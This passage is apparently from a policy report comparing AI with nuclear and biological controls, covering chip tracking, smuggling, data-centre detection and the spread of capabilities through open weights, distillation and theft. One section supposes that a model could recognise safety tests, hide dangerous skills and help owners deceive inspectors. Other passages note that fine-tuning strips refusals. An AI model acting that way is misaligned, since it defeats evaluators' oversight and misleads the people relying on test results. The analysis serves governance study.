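One commenter on the post pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that plants and animals are equally static targets. Another doubted that immunology is well understood, and said that an immunologist, if asked whether a new vaccine would cause a harmful reaction, would insist on laboratory tests and trials. Manheim replied that biologists have trusted methods for finding the answer, even if they are slow and expensive, whereas AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment reveals little about how people might misuse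 it later. This objection is more serious than the three in the original post, because biosafety levels and reviews of risky experiments both require someone to judge the danger in advance.

A third commenter questioned the title, arguing that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are similar in general, since two people may be alike in anatomy and have opposite tastes in films. A difference between AI and pathogens therefore matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. Manheim conceded that "often unhelpful" might have been a better title and accepted some limited comparisons, such as using COVID-19 to show why people should act early against something that grows exponentially. But Manheim still strongly opposed the claim that AI needs to be regulated as pathogens are. Manheim also thought that most people who draw the comparison in public are not careful enough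 to separate that claim from the limited comparisons, so by the end of the exchange Manheim and the commenter disagreed more about how people argue than about AI or biology.

### Systems that respond to their examiners

AI also differs from bombs and pathogens in that it can pursue goals and could take into account the people examining it. One of Manheim's readers touched on this difference by remarking that the risks from "intelligent organisms" are endless. Plutonium has no aims, and a virus can evolve resistance to a drug but cannot know that anyone is studying it. AI developers now build systems that pursue a goal through many steps, writing and running their own code along the way.

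Nuclear inspectors have only ever had to deal with deception by people. Iraqi officials could mislead the IAEA about their activities, but they could not make uranium give a false reading. Inspectors can therefore check a government's story against the material. An AI evaluator may have no such independent evidence, because the evaluator measures the model's own behaviour. A model that detected a safety test might hide a dangerous skill or behave well until the test ended, and the evaluator would then record a falsely reassuring result.

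A crisis simulation from early 2026 gives some evidence that models can mislead. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence institution, researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a nuclear confrontation. All three reasoned about their opponents' psychology and signalled intentions they did not plan to follow, and none backed down under acute pressure. Bluffing is part of such a role, and human players do it too, so the simulation shows that these models could deceive an opponent when the situation rewarded it, but not that they would deceive a safety tester.

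This difference affects some controls more than others. The number of chips in a data centre does not depend on the behaviour of the model running on them, so chip inspections are much less vulnerable than controls that depend on judging the model itself, such as Anthropic's safety levels. Containment is also harder, because a virus escapes through accidents such as a torn glove or a failed filter, while a capable model might search for weaknesses. It could also help its owner deceive inspectors, which would make even chip inspections less reliable.

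Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which nobody can do with a bomb or a virus. Fine-tuning can remove this safeguard, but it is still one that people may overlook if they look only for nuclear or biological controls to copy.

### What scholars borrow

Hatz's review offers the fullest defence of studying nuclear history despite all these differences. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up the reference lists of the works selected. Included works had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. In the remaining 43 works, Hatz found three uses for the comparison that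 do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely.

The first is to supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined theories of arms races and patent races, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched.

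Nuclear history also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project, which Toby Ord takes as a warning that a leading AI developer should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give it time later, because its main ideas would leak and competitors would stay close behind.

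The third use is to widen the range of options. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and governments seriously discussed it for a few years after the war. Scholars who propose an international monopoly over compute can point out that statesmen once considered something equally radical. People may take such a proposal more seriously because of the precedent, but the precedent is little evidence that the proposal would work, since the Baruch Plan failed.

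Specialists outside Hatz's sample borrow in similar ways. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research, and summed up their view of the comparison as "informative and incomplete". They doubted anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation system, and preferred to start with smaller agreements and regular meetings between experts. In the paper for that meeting, Panda recommended something like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful for thinking about power, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear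 weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to their use.

Panda criticizes the comparison but still borrows from it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls the comparison "troubled" but counts verification among the areas where it gives useful guidance. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw another lesson from nuclear history, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

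### Does selective borrowing rescue the comparison?

Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but mostly concedes that nuclear controls do not carry over to AI. Hatz counts finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson, and such a warning can be valuable even if every nuclear control would fail. But this is little help to an official deciding whether to set up an inspectorate.

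The concession has exceptions. Sastry and colleagues and Baker, all included in the review, want to adapt an actual control. Hatz also finds optimism among scholars of nuclear power plant safety. Some would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Others suggest reporting rules for accidents and near misses, or laws that make operators liable for the harm their systems cause. All of these could work without anything scarce or radioactive to inspect. But aviation has similar rules, and several of the same scholars draw on it too, so on this subject their views are close to those of Horowitz and Kahn.

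There is also a risk that nothing could count against the comparison. If similarities serve as models and differences as warnings, the history of shipping or banking would qualify too. Nuclear history deserves its special place only if it teaches something that other histories do not. The best candidate is probably the record of hostile powers agreeing to inspections while each feared that the other would cheat. Hatz cannot settle whether that record is more useful than the alternatives, because the works Hatz selected already treated the nuclear case as useful.

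Even using nuclear history as a warning requires some similarity between the cases. The United States was the only country with the bomb when it proposed the Baruch Plan. No country has such a monopoly on AI today, so rivals might respond differently to a similar offer. Hatz also reports that scholars in the field worry about drawing conclusions from a single case, since nobody can repeat the 1940s with different decisions to see which ones mattered. Borrowed concepts can also mislead, and the essay on nuclear winter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack may encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

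### The facts in dispute

People who want to carry over the controls, people who reject the comparison and people who borrow selectively disagree mainly about these questions:

- For how long can a few countries keep others from buying advanced chips or making their own?
- Will the most dangerous abilities remain limited to models that need enormous amounts of compute, or will cheaper and open-weight models soon have them too?
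- Does the danger from AI grow by degrees, or is there a point, such as superintelligence, at which the first to arrive gains a decisive advantage?
- Can inspectors find out what chips are doing without learning secrets that their owners would refuse to share?
- Can evaluators recognise a dangerous model before its release, even if the model recognises that they are testing it?
- Do the states and companies competing over AI behave enough like the nuclear rivals of the Cold War for that history to be a guide?

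## Whether the dangerous ingredients can be seen and counted

Inspectors can only control what they can find. Fissile material is the standard example of a danger outsiders can find and measure, and pathogens of one they can't. Some of AI's ingredients are as easy to find as a nuclear plant, while others are even harder to find than a virus.

### What gives nuclear material away

Uranium and plutonium emit neutrons and gamma rays, but in very different amounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*, a kilogram of plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons a second, and a kilogram of highly enriched uranium emits three. By one estimate from weapon scientists, a bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium or 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, either of which would fit in a shoebox. That much plutonium would emit about 300,000 neutrons a second,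 and that much uranium fewer than 80.

The highly enriched uranium used in bombs is hard to detect in transit because its radiation is faint and easily shielded. In 2002 and again in 2003, ABC News shipped a 6.8-kilogram cylinder of depleted uranium into American ports inside a lead-lined pipe. Depleted uranium cannot fuel a bomb, but its radiation is similarly faint. Customs officers selected both containers for extra screening and let both through. The analysts who supplied the cylinder calculated in *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling*, published in Scientific American, that a millimetre of lead can reduce the radiation from highly enriched uranium to less than 5 per cent of the natural background at two metres. The Department of Homeland Security replied that its inspectors would have caught highly enriched uranium. Scanners that work like X-ray machines can also reveal uranium, because it is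 very dense and lead shielding only enlarges the shadow, but the scanner used in 2003 missed the cylinder.

Enrichment plants leave better evidence. Uranium particles too small to see escape from the equipment and settle on floors, walls and clothing. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles to determine how highly the uranium was enriched. The particles are hard to remove. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric, an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had renovated the building first. The IAEA later judged that most of the particles had probably arrived on second-hand foreign equipment, as Iran claimed, so inspectors can establish that uranium was present more reliably than they can establish who enriched it.

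Inspectors still have to know which building to visit. A reactor that makes plutonium gives off heat that satellites can detect, but a centrifuge hall that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year may draw less than a megawatt and look like any other industrial building. In 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges that it had installed in an existing building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site.

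Nuclear controls depend more on counting material at the few plants that can make it, and tracking it from then on, than on detecting radiation in shipping containers. AI chips give off no such radiation, but this matters less if officials can count the chips at the factory and track them afterwards.

### Why pathogens give almost nothing away

A freeze-dried sample of a dangerous microbe fits in a small vial. Hospitals, universities and breweries own the same kinds of incubators, freezers and fermenters used to grow and store more of it. A genetic test can identify a microbe, but only if the inspector samples the right freezer or surface. Even a positive result may mean little, because many laboratories hold dangerous species to develop vaccines and treatments.

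Even the owners of dangerous material sometimes lose track of it. In 2014, US government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus that had been there since about the 1950s. Secret programmes can also grow very large without outsiders learning much about them. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it banned. Western governments began to grasp the scale of this work only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

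Biological controls rely mostly on laboratories declaring what they hold. They work reasonably well for laboratories that want to obey the rules, but one that declares nothing may escape them entirely.

### Counting chips at the factory

AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and few plants can make the best ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent. A government with access to the records of TSMC and the main chip designers could count almost all the chips they produce.

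Outsiders without those records can make a fair estimate. The research group Epoch AI uses public information to estimate the world's stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", each matching the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog*.

Detectability transfers to newly made chips, with changes. Production records replace the uranium measurements made at an enrichment plant, and they work because there are so few producers. This conclusion would change if there were a large second supply of chips that the record-keepers couldn't track. China's Huawei is the most likely source, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

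### How many chips a large training run needs

How much it matters if some chips go missing depends on how many a dangerous project would need. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that lawmakers have used to mark out frontier models, and suppose that the developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic long standard for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. The number of chips is then

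10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 32,000.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster needs about 45 megawatts. That is enough for about 45,000 American homes, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt serves about a million.

The same run can leave a much smaller trace. Most frontier developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and draws roughly 2 kilowatts on the same basis. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, or split them between several sites.

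| How the developer does the 10²⁶ FLOP run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| H100s, 8-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| B200s, 8-bit arithmetic, 90 days | 6,400 | 13 MW |
| B200s, 8-bit arithmetic, 180 days | 3,200 | 6.4 MW |
| The same, split equally across ten sites | 320 at each site | 0.6 MW at each site |

These figures assume 40 per cent utilisation throughout, which is too high for the later rows, because chips are harder to keep fully used when their arithmetic is faster, and slow connections between sites waste time. But even if the split run needed twice as many chips, each site would draw little more than a megawatt, about as much as a large office complex. The run would use as much computation as before, but an observer looking for a 45-megawatt data centre would miss it.

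Meanwhile, frontier training runs are becoming more conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even with B200s, that would take about 2 gigawatts of power. Outside observers should therefore find it easier to spot the leaders, but harder to spot someone repeating what the leaders did a few years earlier.

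### Following chips after the sale

Smugglers have shown how easily officials lose track of chips once they leave the factory. The largest known case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that the company repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

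Before the manufacturer's auditors came, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels so that they could stick them on the dummies. A court has not yet tested these claims. If they are true, the inspectors were relying on labels that could be moved from one machine to another, which are much weaker evidence than the radiation that identifies plutonium. Switching the dummies on would have shown that they did not work.

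Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) offers the most detailed estimate. It puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

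Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year, which gave 700,000. The first method depends heavily on a guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The two results are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both methods draw partly on the same news reports.

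The list of cases may also count some chips twice. One entry is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated this as separate from the Supermicro case, but an updated indictment in December 2026 alleges that some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

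Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS (2025)). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

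Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low.

Chips that have already been sold cannot currently be reliably detected and counted. Epoch AI's central estimate is enough chips to fill about twenty of the 32,000-chip clusters in the example above, and even its lowest estimate would fill nine. Records of sales and resales were supposed to reveal chips the way radiation reveals nuclear material, but they have missed too many. That would change if officials could regularly confirm where most chips were. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to use signal delays, which could show roughly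 where each one is. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the location. Inspectors could also visit and make the servers do some work, but only at sites they know about.

### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres are much easier to find than the chips inside them. Nearly all the electricity a data centre draws turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts use this to find sites and estimate their size. They search satellite images for places that have cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count and measure the fans, work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power and then its number of chips.

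The method can be surprisingly accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts measured seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They believe their estimates of the power used by the computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. But they once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size.

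Open-source coverage of AI data centres has grown quickly. In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 per cent, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent.

These percentages don't measure how well the analysts could find hidden sites, because they found many of the sites through company announcements, news stories and permits. For example, they recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had data centres there. A secret site would provide no such clue. But the missing 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden, because the team is small and has mainly been adding the largest sites first. A government with its own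 satellites and spies could probably do better.

A government could also look for heat and electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest infrared imaging, power-grid data and customs records that show a sudden rise in chip imports. They add that an owner could evade these methods by building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water, by putting the data centre inside a power plant so its consumption is less noticeable, or by using older or locally made chips that never cross a border. Each of these makes a big project slower or more expensive, but a determined state could still do any of them.

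High power use also does not prove that anyone is training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) notes that climate simulation and financial modelling can look similar from outside, and that no published study reports how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also measures network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Training also leaves no equivalent of uranium particles. If the owner finishes a forbidden run and wipes the records, the chips look the same as before.

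Large data centres can be detected, as nuclear facilities can, but by different signs. Inspectors would look for heat, cooling equipment and power connections instead of radiation and uranium particles, and at this scale those signs are easier to see from a distance than a centrifuge hall. No government is known to have hidden a gigawatt site, although few have had a reason to try. If one were found to have run unnoticed for a year or two, the conclusion that large data centres are detectable would need to change.

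Small or scattered sites cannot be reliably detected. Epoch AI says that its data often omits sites below 100 megawatts, and that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. The 45-megawatt cluster in the example is below that size. A 100-megawatt site full of B200s could complete the same run in about twelve days if it achieved the speeds in the table. MIRI adds that watching large sites encourages cheats to spread a training run across many small ones. It recommends tracking mainly chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. But chips can be smuggled, so small sites will probably remain hard to detect until officials can track chips after they are sold.

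### Weights, data and algorithms

Satellites and radiation detectors can't detect model weights, and in one respect weights are harder to detect than a pathogen. A customs officer who found a vial could send it to a laboratory to learn what it contained, but an encrypted model file looks like random numbers, so an officer who found a frontier model on a drive would have no way to tell what it was.

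Training data are just as easy to move. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the results home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The plan did not require any restricted chip to enter China, so a customs search for chips would have found nothing on either journey, although the data centres were large and easy to see.

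Algorithms are even harder to detect, since a researcher can take an important idea to a new employer just by remembering it. Developers can watch for unusually large transfers out of their networks, which may catch someone stealing model weights. This monitoring helps developers protect their weights, but it doesn't show outsiders who else already has them.

Inspectors cannot reliably detect model weights, data or algorithms. This could change for weights if developers found a reliable way to make a model run only on registered chips, because inspectors could then look for the chips instead of the file. Such a lock would have to withstand an owner who tried to remove it, and it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. No comparable lock is expected for data or algorithms.

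## How quickly dangerous capability spreads

Officials can count chips but not copies of a model, and how much this matters depends on how fast a capability spreads from its first holder to others. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate is useful against a danger that takes twenty years to spread, but comes too late for one that spreads in six months.

### Nuclear weapons: nine states in eight decades

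Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because the equipment for making bomb material is much harder to get than a bomb design. The rotors of enrichment centrifuges, for example, must spin faster than sound without breaking, and few factories can make them. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross borders. Secrecy about bomb design does not explain the slow spread. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources,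 and within three years they had a design that would apparently have worked, though they had no plutonium. Politics also slowed the spread, since Germany and Japan could have built bombs but chose to rely on American protection.

Controls failed most seriously with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Libya also received drawings of a warhead. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons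 programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

Even with this help, the buyers moved slowly. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but never got a working plant. The network leaked almost everything that can be leaked, but its customers still faced years of difficult engineering that someone with a stolen AI model would not face.

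### Biology: public sequences and practised hands

Unlike a uranium bomb, a pathogen can be made without an enrichment plant. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and companies make DNA to order, though many screen orders for dangerous sequences. Since about 2000, the price of made-to-order genes has fallen from several dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code) to less than ten cents. In 2017, news emerged that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

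An experienced virologist led that team. Much of what such people know is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known harm.

Specialists disagree about how strong this barrier is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They believe that the simplest kinds of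 misuse need only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Their argument relies mainly on their own laboratory experience, but if they are right, one person could overcome the barrier in biology with months of practice, rather than it taking a state years of work.

### AI is expensive to make and nearly free to copy

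The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier would occupy 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts. Copying a 200-gigabyte file of model weights over a one-gigabit connection takes less than half an hour and costs almost nothing.

Chip controls restrict only the expensive step, training. A model's capabilities can still spread if the developer releases the weights, someone steals them, a competitor distils the model, or better methods make a similar model cheap to train.

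### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. It combined the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better.

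Epoch AI used a lenient test for whether an open model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. CAISI had committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI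 suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate.

Several later estimates are available. CAISI assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July (CAISI (2026)), and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that favours open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. The others come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

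| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), overall ability | About 6 months |
| Semafor, citing AISI | Best open models (August 2026), cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed (September 2026) | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (October 2026), cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026), overall scores | 93 days |

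A model can match the frontier in general ability but be well behind it in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

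Models that lag behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because users can get around them.

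The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and the lag would grow if their makers stopped releasing weights or the Chinese government forbade it. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so the time before an open model matches a new capability may be longer than these figures.

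### Distillation and theft

Distillation can take little data and computing time. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in a project called s1, trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The Alibaba model could already do a lot of mathematics, so the answers probably mainly trained it to reason at greater length.

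Companies also appear to distil on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer can close such accounts when it finds them, but it cannot retrieve the answers already collected.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may spread some abilities faster than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a model trained this way learns little about subjects on which the other refuses to answer. If so, refusals slow the spread of dangerous skills, though they do little to stop general ability from being copied.

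A thief, by contrast, would get all of a model's abilities at once, and could take a model its developer had never released. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights. The best-known leak required little skill. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft might spread the capability to just one more holder, while a public leak would make it available to anyone.

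### The falling cost of a given capability

A latecomer who has no access to anyone else's model can simply wait until training becomes cheaper. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The time for the requirement to fall tenfold is then

8 months × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months.

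A capability that requires 32,000 H100s today would require 3,200 in a little over two years, and 320 in about four and a half. The estimated time for each tenfold fall ranges from 17 to 47 months.

Compute requirements may have fallen even faster for some recent models. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one eighty-sixth as much. However, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels both the Grok 4 and GPT-5 estimates speculative. Distillation may also have helped Kimi K2.5, in which case part of the saving was compute that another company had paid for.

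Running a capable model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

### How much time controls on production buy

Chip export controls account for an unknown part of the eight-month American lead that CAISI measured. This and the other lags were measured while the United States was already restricting sales to China and smugglers were getting around the restrictions, and nobody knows how much smaller the gap would be if China could buy freely.

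A terrorist group or small state that cannot train a frontier model has to wait until someone publishes one, which at present also takes months. If every developer kept its most dangerous models closed and secure, such a group would have to wait for training to require fewer chips. At Ho's central rate, a group with 320 chips would wait about four and a half years before it could train a model that now takes 32,000. Chip controls therefore delay these groups much longer when developers also protect their weights.

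Even a few months may be useful, because a software company can use the newest closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers can use an open model to exploit them. The Firefox test shows, however, that fixes must reach users quickly. Defences against a new disease take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and that was exceptionally fast.

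### Whether a model makes up for a novice's lack of skill

Someone who has a copy of a model may still be unable to do harm with it. A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to work in a laboratory. Several studies have tested how much AI can help a beginner with that laboratory work.

AI helps a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet, while 47 with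 scientific training and programming experience used one or the other throughout. Novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible.

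In the laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

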